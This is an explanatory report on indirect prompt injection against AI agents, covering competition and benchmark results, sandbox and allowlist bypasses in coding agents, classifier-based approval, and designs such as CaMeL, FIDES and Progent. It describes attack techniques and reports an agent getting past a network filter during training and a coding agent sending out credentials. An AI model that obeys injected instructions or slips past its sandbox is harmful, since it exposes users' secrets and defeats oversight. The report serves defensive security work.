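These attackers had large computing budgets, and the team didn't try to measure how much effort each defence adds for an attacker. A defence that adds a day of computing could still put off a criminal who wants to send one cheap text to thousands of people. But Google's attackers found working texts against an undefended model for under $10, so the price could rise a lot before attacks stop being worthwhile. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence separately, so their results don't rule out that several together would do better.

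### A public competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition with a $40,000 prize pool. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

An attack usually counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and kept any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. The second condition lowers the success rates. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those attempts also kept it out of the final answer.

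Other conditions favoured the attackers. They could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, and most of the models ran with extended reasoning turned off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. The bound is only approximate, because the averages include many attempts by beginners and a skilled attacker could do better.

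The average also doesn't show how widely the attacks worked. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, but participants succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Successes continued at a roughly constant rate for every model, so more attempts would probably have led to successes in more scenarios.

The organisers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 succeeded on Opus 4.5. Attacks that have worked on the most resistant models are therefore the better choice for a developer's retest. One family of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so retraining one model against it would leave the others vulnerable.

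Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model they had first succeeded against, though at least half succeeded again on the Claude and GPT models. If an attack succeeds half the time, one failed rerun after retraining is almost no evidence that the repair worked. Even if the repair had no effect, five reruns in a row would fail about 3% of the time.

As a form of coordinated disclosure, the competition's organisers gave each participating company the attacks on its own models, and gave the full set to government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. They published only 95 attacks, all against Qwen, and none of these worked on the closed models. They don't report which vulnerabilities the companies have since fixed. They recommend defences that limit what the agent can do regardless of the model's output, such as CaMeL and other permission rules enforced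 outside the model.

### Injection rates in 2026 system cards

Anthropic publishes more figures on prompt injection than its main competitors. According to VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic's May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8 covers tool use, coding, computer use and browsing, and shows how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts. Google publishes no prompt injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta relies on AgentDojo.

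Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, says that prompt injection brought the largest gains over Opus 4.8 in its tests of agent safety. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives two of the rates. These and earlier results for Opus 4.5 show how much the conditions matter:

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Public competition, all attempts | 0.5% |
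| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark, 1, 10 and 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, model alone | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | 1.4% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | 0% |

The attack success rate for Opus 4.5 was 0.5% or 63%, depending on the test. In its browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Its older safeguards lowered the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while its improved ones lowered it to 1.4%, so work outside the model made a large difference in this test.

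The zero for Opus 5 is impressive and probably reflects a real improvement. But even if the 129 scenarios were independent, the true rate could still be about 2.3%. The result also comes from the company's own test, and attackers in the Gray Swan test still succeeded 2.0% of the time. The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved the problem for browsers is premature until outside attackers have put as much effort into attacking the model as they put into earlier ones.

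### Whether the test tested anything

A run without a successful attack counts as evidence only if the agent faced the attack. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in tests that feed agents faulty tool results. The faulty results are errors rather than attacks, but the same reasoning applies.

In one test, an airline's customer service agent tries to change a reservation. The tool reports success but saves nothing, which the agent can discover by looking up the reservation. A tester can conclude that the agent ignores contrary evidence only if the agent saw the unchanged reservation before telling the customer that the flight had changed.

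In the main analysis of this fault, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. They had seen the contrary evidence beforehand in only 17 of those 101 runs, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The test therefore mostly shows that agents don't check, which needs a different fix from ignoring evidence. For example, a developer could have the tool return the saved reservation. In a separate comparison, removing a cue to look up the reservation raised the number of runs with this mistake from 76 to all 115.

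Injection tests also need a check that the agent read the attack. Google always placed the attack in the text that Gemini retrieved, and Anthropic's browser rates count only attacks that the model encountered. If an agent read the hostile text in only 100 of 300 runs, the developer has 100 tests, and the possible success rate rises from 1% to 3%.

He and colleagues also recommend measuring separately whether an agent avoids an error, whether it later corrects what it says, and whether it undoes the effects. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end. That doesn't show that it undid anything it had already done, such as forwarding a private email.

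Automatic judges often miss these differences. Across 1,191 runs, He and colleagues tested five agent configurations and had people check 120 of the runs as a reference. The most accurate automatic method for finding where an agent first relied on the error identified the exact step in only 51% of cases. It also wrongly reported reliance in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had received the faulty result but hadn't relied on it. A developer who uses a model to score a retest should have a person read a sample of the runs, including some the model scored as safe.

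## Coding agents: command lists, approval prompts and sandboxes

VeriGrey's attacks on Gemini CLI reached files outside the project through the agent's command-line tool. This tool passes the model's text to a shell, the program that interprets typed commands and starts other programs. A shell can do nearly everything its user can. Coding agents need the tool to install packages, run tests and use Git, so their developers can't remove it the way Anthropic removed `git_init`. Instead, they put checks between the model and the shell.

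### Five checks on a command

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test, and a file in the project hides an instruction to send the user's login keys to a stranger. The model obeys and writes a command that would upload the keys. Up to five checks could stop it:

| Check | What it goes by | What it can't take into account |
|---|---|---|
| List of forbidden commands | The text of the command | Other ways to write the same command |
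| List of allowed commands | The program's name, sometimes its arguments | What the program will do with the files and settings it finds |
| Approval by the user | The command on the screen and the user's own intentions | The contents of a script, or earlier steps the agent took without asking |
| Approval by a classifier | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Anything the user never wrote down or the designers left out |
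| Sandbox enforced by the operating system | The file or network address a program tries to reach | Whether the user wanted the action |

A sandbox that blocks the network stops this upload however the model writes the command. But the same sandbox would let the agent delete every file in the project, because the agent is supposed to change those files. A user or a classifier that compares the deletion with the request might stop it.

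Agents combine these checks differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the company's coding agent, Codex, edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, while the operating system blocks network access and writes outside the folder. Codex asks the user when it needs to go beyond those limits. According to Anthropic's *How we approach security*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, starts with stricter limits and can only read until the user permits an edit or a command.

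### MS-Agent: a list of forbidden patterns

MS-Agent is an open-source agent framework from ModelScope, a model-sharing platform started by Alibaba. Its shell tool checks each command with a function called `check_safe()`, which uses regular expressions to look for forbidden patterns. According to CERT/CC's *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), an attacker could get past the default patterns by encoding a command or using different shell syntax (CVE-2026-2256). The attacker may only need to place an indirect prompt injection in a document that the agent summarises.

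The developers had assumed they could recognise a dangerous command by its text. PALChain's filters failed because of the same assumption. Filtering by text is especially hard in shells because a command can assemble another program's name from pieces as it runs, so the full name never appears in the text the filter checks.

CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, notified ModelScope on 15 January 2026 and published the flaw on 2 March, when ModelScope had provided neither a patch nor a statement. ModelScope's reporting policy covers prompt injection that leads to unsafe tool use and commits ModelScope to coordinating a fix, but it is undated and may be newer than the report.

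OSV's entry for CVE-2026-2256 lists a last affected version but no fixed version. The last affected version may just be the newest one somebody checked, so later versions aren't necessarily safe.

Users therefore have to protect themselves. CERT/CC advises them to give MS-Agent only trusted content, run it in a sandbox with as few privileges as possible, and replace its list of forbidden commands with a strict list of allowed ones. Restricting it to trusted content would rule out many of the tasks people want an agent for. The sandbox is more practical, because a user can set one up without changing MS-Agent's code.

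### Cursor: an allowed list with exceptions

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent. In one of its modes, the agent automatically runs commands that are on the user's allowed list and asks before running any others.

Researchers have bypassed this list several times. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-54131*, attackers could run a forbidden command in versions before Cursor 1.3 by placing it inside an allowed one, a shell feature called command substitution. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) describes a similar trick using different shell syntax, which worked from version 1.3.4 until 2.0. In both cases, Cursor's parser and the shell parsed the same line differently.

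An attacker could exploit CVE-2026-22708 without hiding a command. Shells carry out built-in commands themselves instead of starting another program. NVD's *CVE-2026-22708* explains that Cursor ran some of these commands without asking, even though they weren't on the allowed list. The commands could change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. A prompt injection could therefore alter a setting so that a trusted command later did something harmful. *The Agent Security Paradox* (Lisichkin, 2026) points out that even an empty allowed list didn't prevent this.

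Cursor had wrongly assumed that these built-ins were harmless. The list also depended on a trusted command doing the same thing every time. Asking the user didn't fully solve the problem either, because the command shown could be ordinary when the dangerous change had been made earlier, without a prompt.

Cursor now asks the user about any command that its parser can't classify, which is how an allowed list should treat unknown commands. Lisichkin, of the security company Pillar Security, reported the flaw in August 2025. Cursor called it a systemic issue in September and released the fix in January 2026. Cursor also discourages users from relying on allowed lists and describes its own list as "best-effort".

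Lisichkin would drop the lists and let agents run any command in an isolated environment. Cursor has moved in this direction. According to its *Agent Sandboxing*, the company built a sandbox without network access instead of a much more detailed list. But some commands have to run outside the sandbox, for example to publish finished code, so Cursor still needs a way to decide which ones may. Adding the sandbox in version 2.0 also didn't fix the flaw in the list, which remained until 2.3.

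### Codex CLI: a boundary chosen by the model

Codex CLI, the command-line version of OpenAI's agent, had a flaw in how it set up its sandbox. The sandbox should let commands write only in the folder where the user started the session. The model can choose each command's working directory as part of its tool call. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), Codex could use that directory as the sandbox's writable folder.

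A manipulated model could therefore move the sandbox boundary by requesting to run a command elsewhere, then write files and run commands wherever the Codex program itself had permission. The network block still worked, which made it harder for an attacker to send out stolen data.

The developers had assumed that a command and its security policy always used the same folder. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2025) describes the fix, which treats the two folders as separate values in the code for both macOS and Linux. From version 0.39.0, Codex determines the boundary from the folder where the user started the session. Users of the code editor extension needed version 0.4.12 to get the fix.

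The operating system enforced the rule it received, but the rule was wrong. In taint-style terms, the argument supplied by the model was the source and the sandbox's configuration was the sink. Developers who review a sandbox should therefore list every value that sets its limits and check that the model can't influence any of them.

### Claude Code's sandbox

When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but needed approval to write, run shell commands or use the network. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users developed approval fatigue within weeks, paying less attention to each request as the requests piled up. In the company's usage data, users approved about 93% of prompts.

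Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox that lets the agent run shell commands within set limits without asking. Commands can write only in the project folder. They can reach the internet only through a proxy (a relay program outside the sandbox) that checks each site against an approved list and prompts the user about new ones. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts.

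The sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. With unrestricted network access, an agent could send out the user's login keys. If it could write to any file, it could change one that another program later runs outside the sandbox, and so gain network access. Claude Code's sandbox allows reading more widely than writing, so unless the user also blocks access to the folder containing the keys, the network restriction may be the only thing protecting those keys.

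The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Anthropic doesn't report how many people or sessions this covers, or how it made the comparison. Other users may see a smaller reduction if their projects need access to more websites or folders. Cursor reports that its sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that when they do stop, it is mostly to ask for internet access. The two companies count different things, so these figures don't show which sandbox is better.

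Fewer prompts can also make people less likely to turn protection off. Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, recalls that before Codex had a Windows sandbox, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access.

The code editor Zed also forbids its agent to write to `.git`, the folder where Git keeps a project's history and settings. Cyata's attack on the MCP Git server worked by planting a command in such settings, so this rule blocks a route that merely limiting the agent to the project folder would not.

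### Attacks that a working sandbox allowed

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's desktop agent for general office work. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and can access only the folders the user shares with it. Its network rules allowed connections to Anthropic's service, which it needs to work.

A researcher outside the company found that a file in the shared folder could contain hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. The agent then used the key to upload the user's other files to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the approved list.

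Anthropic had treated the list as a choice of destinations, but approving a site also approves everything anyone can do there. The repaired proxy accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects an attacker's key. Such a rule is harder to write for a public code-hosting site, where a developer may have good reasons to use many accounts and projects.

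Three other flaws affected Claude Code before any of its permission rules applied. When a user opened a project, Claude Code acted on material from the folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In the most direct case, a settings file in the project could name a command, and Claude Code ran it immediately. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it now waits for the user's answer before processing these files.

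Isolation can also hide an agent's activity from a company's security team. Companies often install software that monitors employees' computers for suspicious behaviour, but this software can't inspect what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but acknowledges that these aren't equivalent to live monitoring.

In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during a training run, according to the Press Trust of India, so developers have to test sandboxes too.

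### Auto mode: approval by a classifier

An agent in a sandbox sometimes needs to act outside it. In auto mode, Claude Code sends requests for such actions to a language model instead of the user. Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August 2026.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier checks shell commands, web requests and most other actions. File reads and searches go ahead without this check, as do edits in the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it runs again with time to reason, and the second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

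The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also leaves out tool results, so hostile text from a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate detector scans those results for prompt injections and adds a warning to what the agent reads.

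Because of these omissions, if the agent in ChainFuzzer's example downloads a patch and runs it, the classifier receives the commands but not the contents of the patch. Auto mode's default rules help by blocking code from outside repositories. The classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up or made up the number of a job it tries to cancel. Rules that track where data came from, such as CaMeL's, are better suited to this problem.

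Auto mode also suspends any permission that would let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a user's standing approval for every Python command. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent has to ask the user.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error | Quick answer only | Full process |
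|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Blocked a harmless action | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Allowed a dangerous action | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Allowed a dangerous action | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second answer makes the agent much less annoying, but it lets through about three times as many dangerous actions. A developer who cares more about safety than about avoiding interruptions might prefer to have a person review everything the quick answer flags.

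The 17% comes to about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample contains only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, and actions nobody noticed may be harder to catch. Anthropic also used this set to tune the quick answer and choose what information to give the classifier, so the results may look somewhat better than they would on new cases.

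In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every wording it tried outweighed the benefits.

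Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds a prompt injection test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without any permission checks, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model. Google's retest of Gemini 2.5 had the same weakness because it used old attacks.

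The same test gives better evidence for automatic approval in Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review, a reduction of about 70%. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published its post, so these figures may be out of date.

### Does a person in the loop help?

Anthropic more recently reported that users approve 97% of prompts. This doesn't prove that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, which suggests that they read some requests, but people can also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

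Anthropic's controlled study is much more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because the command never ran.

Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed six that they had refused, so adding the testers' review to auto mode would have raised the total only to 943.

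The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline fits approval fatigue. But even early on they approved about five out of six, so fewer prompts alone wouldn't make people reliable reviewers.

The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. The study comes from a company with a commercial interest in replacing the prompts. Independent researchers should repeat it with developers working on their own projects. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large, though, that the classifier would probably still do better on obvious dangers.

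Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions its safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a language model judged the harm. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged in each mode, so they don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions.

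Many users don't review each command. Of Claude Code users, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or told it to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. For these users, a classifier that misses 17% of dangerous actions is a large improvement. Anthropic says the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt, and still recommends that people review important changes to live systems.

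Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to supervise the overall direction instead of each step. That can be sensible for edits, which they can undo, but interrupting an agent after it has sent out a password does not reverse the leak.

An attack can also reach the agent through its user. In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary instructions with one to read the employee's cloud login details and send them to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The model had no reason to treat this as a hijacking, because the instruction came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would reliably have stopped the attack. Auto mode's newer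 rules also forbid sending secrets out, even at the user's request, but a classifier applies those rules and can make mistakes.

Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard against dangerous shell commands, and the evidence for relying on it is poor. It is more useful for a few decisions that users understand and care about, such as whether to publish a private project. The agent should describe the consequence in plain words, because a user can judge "make this code public" much more easily than the command that does it.

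### Turning a bypass into a regression test

When OpenAI fixed the Codex sandbox, it also added a test named `sandbox_distinguishes_command_and_policy_cwds` ("cwd" is short for current working directory). The test checks that the program keeps the folder a command runs in separate from the folder used to set the sandbox's limits. If a later change mixes them up again, the test should fail before OpenAI releases that version.

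A developer can build such a test from almost any reported bypass by sending its tool call directly to the permission code, as the calculator's regression test does. For a command list, the test checks whether the code makes the right decision. In Cursor's case, a built-in command that changes the environment should trigger an approval request when the allowed list is empty. For a sandbox, the test should run the command and check that no file appeared outside the permitted folder.

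The developer also needs to test an action that the sandbox should allow, such as writing a file inside the project, to catch a sandbox that blocks everything. Both tests have to run on every supported operating system because macOS and Linux enforce the limits differently.

OpenAI added another test of this kind in March 2026. Codex keeps a project's settings in a folder called `.codex`, which the agent isn't supposed to change. A gap in the rule apparently let the agent create the folder if it didn't exist yet. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* (2026) describes the repair and a test that tries to create the missing folder. The agent can still read the folder, so it loses little that it needs.

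A test for one bypass won't catch the next one, as the history of Cursor's list shows. Developers should also test the general rule that any command the parser can't classify requires approval. They could use a fuzzer to generate thousands of unusual shell commands and compare how the parser interprets each one with what the shell does in a disposable sandbox. This would take little compute because it doesn't need a language model.

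A classifier needs a different kind of test, because its output can vary. Anthropic gave the safety company Apollo Research two weeks to attack auto mode, then used the successful attacks to improve the classifier. Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A regression test for a classifier therefore has to include attacks the classifier already blocks, run each one several times, and set a limit on how many the classifier may newly miss.

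## CaMeL and other permission rules enforced outside the model

Auto mode can let a dangerous action through because a language model makes the final decision. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, which leaves that decision to ordinary code. The code tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a rule before a tool runs. An attacker's text can still fool a model inside the system, but it can't change the rule.

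Several other groups have taken this approach. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) lists FIDES, Progent, RTBAS and FORGE alongside CaMeL as systems that enforce a fixed policy outside the model instead of training the model to refuse.

### Two models and an interpreter

CaMeL extends an idea from Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), he proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A model without tools reads all the untrusted text, so the model that has the tools never reads any of it.

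Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL handles a request:

1. The planning model reads the user's request but no outside content, and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python.
2. An interpreter built for CaMeL runs the program step by step.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email or a file, it calls the reading model. The answer goes into a variable, and the planning model never sees it.
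4. The interpreter tags each variable with information such as its source and who may read it. A variable derived from another inherits its history.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter checks these tags against the rule for that tool. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

PALChain's filters searched the model's Python for forbidden operations. CaMeL's interpreter instead works through the program's syntax tree itself, so it should carry out only the operations its developers built in.

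### Sending Bob his document

Debenedetti and colleagues use the example of a user who asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write this program:

```
notes = find_meeting_notes()
name = ask_reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
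document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose everyone at the meeting can edit the notes, and one attendee has replaced Bob's address with their own. The Dual LLM pattern alone doesn't stop this attack. The planning model never reads the altered notes and the steps run in the right order, but the reading model returns the attacker's address and the program sends the document there.

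CaMeL also tracks the values. For this program, the labels could look like this:

| Variable | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that several people can edit | Untrusted |
| `name` | The reading model, from `notes` | Untrusted |
| `address` | The reading model, from `notes` | Untrusted |
| `document` | The user's drive, chosen by `name` | Only the user and Bob may read it |

The rule for `send_email` requires the recipient to be an address the user already trusts. If the notes contain Bob's real address and the user has approved it before, the interpreter sends the email without asking. If they contain the attacker's address, the interpreter stops and asks the user.

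The attacker could instead change the document's name, so that Bob receives the company's salary list. Bob is a trusted recipient, so the rule about addresses wouldn't stop this. Preventing it would require a second rule that checks whether the recipient is allowed to read the file. CaMeL's tags can hold that information, but somebody has to write the rule.

The split also has a privacy benefit. Reading is an easier task than planning, so the reading model can be a small one that runs on the user's own computer. The company that hosts the planning model then never receives the contents of the notes.

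### CaMeL's limits

In a passage that Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test VeriGrey. An agent that refused every request would also stop every attack, so the number of ordinary tasks an agent still completes matters just as much. Shi, He and colleagues, who built a competing system, note in *Progent* (2025) that CaMeL reduces this number and requires changes to the agent's internal design.

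Debenedetti and colleagues don't claim to have solved prompt injection completely. Users have to write the security rules and keep them up to date. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's permission settings hard to understand, so he doubts that ordinary users will manage. Good default rules would help, but they can't specify in advance which addresses a particular user trusts.

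Users also have to approve the calls that the rules don't settle, and Debenedetti and colleagues warn that they may tire of this, as Claude Code's users did. CaMeL's approval prompts can at least be better than a coding agent's, because CaMeL tracks where the address came from and can include that information.

Some tasks don't fit the design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the planning model can't write the program, because it isn't allowed to read the email. Behuve Research's *Capability-Based Data Flow Enforcement Against Prompt Injection* describes this problem and a related one, in which the reading model has too little information about the task to pick out the right fact. If the reading model could request help from the planning model, an attacker could use those requests to send text to the planning model.

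The reading model can also be wrong. If an email contains instructions to leave out bad news, the user may still get a misleading summary even though no tool call broke a rule.

### FIDES: labels on everything the agent reads

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system from Microsoft. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one step at a time, rather than requiring the whole plan in advance. It attaches two labels to all data. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read the data, and anything derived from two sources can go only to people who may read both.

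Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know them yet, has asked about them. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, he would be a permitted reader too and the agent could reply.

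FIDES checks two main rules before a tool call. An action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, must not depend on untrusted data, and information may go only to people allowed to read it.

With these rules alone, an agent would lose most of its abilities as soon as it opened an email from a stranger. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does, and the model can pass a variable to a tool without reading the contents. The model can also read the contents, but everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted.

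When the next step depends on the hidden text, a developer can compromise by letting the agent act on a yes-or-no answer about that text. Suppose the user wants the agent to create a calendar event if an email requests a meeting. A separate model without tools reads the email and may answer only yes or no. An attacker can still force the wrong answer, but can't fit an instruction into one bit.

The guarantee covers data that moves directly from one place to another, but not what an observer could work out from the agent's choices. For example, the agent might visit one website when a secret answer is yes and a different one when it's no. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean blocking nearly every publicly visible action after the agent has read anything private.

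### What the checks cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The last four columns show the share of user tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
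| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent with the same checks. Compared with an agent that has no defence, however, average task completion over the four settings falls sharply, from 84% to 50%.

Some of these failures occurred because GPT-4o often confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o, and newer models would probably do better still. But a better model can't fix the many failures that FIDES causes by design. For example, several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES is meant to prevent.

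The zeros also depend on how the team classified attacks and labelled data. AgentDojo's checker counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks, which the team reclassified by hand. Some of the cases it reclassified across the agents were harmless actions that the rules permit, such as certain Slack messages. More importantly, the team marked a field as untrusted if AgentDojo contained an attack that used it, so the labels matched the attacks exactly. A company labelling its own data has to guess where attacks will come from, and it has no protection against attacks through a field it wrongly marks as trusted.

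### Progent: rules on tool calls and their arguments

Progent checks each tool call against a list of rules, such as "allow `send_slack_msg` when the recipient is alice", without tracking data. It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first list from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside.

Unlike CaMeL, Progent can handle a request to follow whatever instructions are in an email. In the Progent paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first rule permits only a search for that email. The task turns out to be posting a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the language model proposes rules that also permit reading emails and posting to Slack.

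A hostile email could prompt the same kind of proposal, for example to permit sending the whole inbox to a stranger. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove relations between sets of conditions, to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of calls that the old rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Someone must approve any proposal from the language model that would allow a new call. Without that approval, the model's proposals can only reduce permissions.

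On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little loss of completed tasks. The test automatically approved every expansion to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee played no part in this result. It depended instead on GPT-4o writing good rules and rarely falling for AgentDojo's standard attacks when updating them. An adaptive attacker who targets the model that writes the rules might do much better. The attack success rate was 2.5% when Progent used only the first list. That result is arguably more reassuring, because GPT-4o writes the first list before it can read any hostile text.

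*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver catches such changes, but someone then has to judge them. Only 6% of updates expanded the permissions, so few need review. When people reviewed the rules in the team's test, no attack succeeded, but these reviewers were presumably looking for attacks. An ordinary user busy with other work would probably miss some.

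Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only permitted calls. If the task is to buy a laptop, a seller's hostile web page can steer the agent to that seller's product without breaking any rule.

Progent's main advantage is convenience. A developer can insert it between an agent and its tools with few code changes, and users of some existing products can route the agent's traffic through it. It also works alongside training. With Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most of these attacks, Progent lowered their success rate from 6.8% to 0.5%.

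### Agents that can do less

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes designs that deliberately limit the tasks an agent can solve. The paper is by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft. Willison (2025), in a piece with the same title, calls it an excellent addition to the field.

Under this approach, a customer service agent might only be able to choose one of ten prepared replies. A hostile message could make the agent choose the wrong reply, but couldn't make it write a new one or send data anywhere. That is enough for many business uses, but the approach doesn't help someone who wants a general assistant.

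| Approach | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text can't change the plan, and calls follow rules about the source and readers of data | A rebuilt agent, hand-written rules, and no tasks whose plan is in the untrusted text |
| FIDES | Untrusted data can't trigger actions with consequences or move private data directly to the wrong people | Labels for every data source and many blocked tasks |
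| Progent | The agent can't gain new permissions without approval | Approvals, and no protection within the permitted calls |
| Design patterns | The agent can't take actions outside its narrow design | A separate agent for each kind of task |

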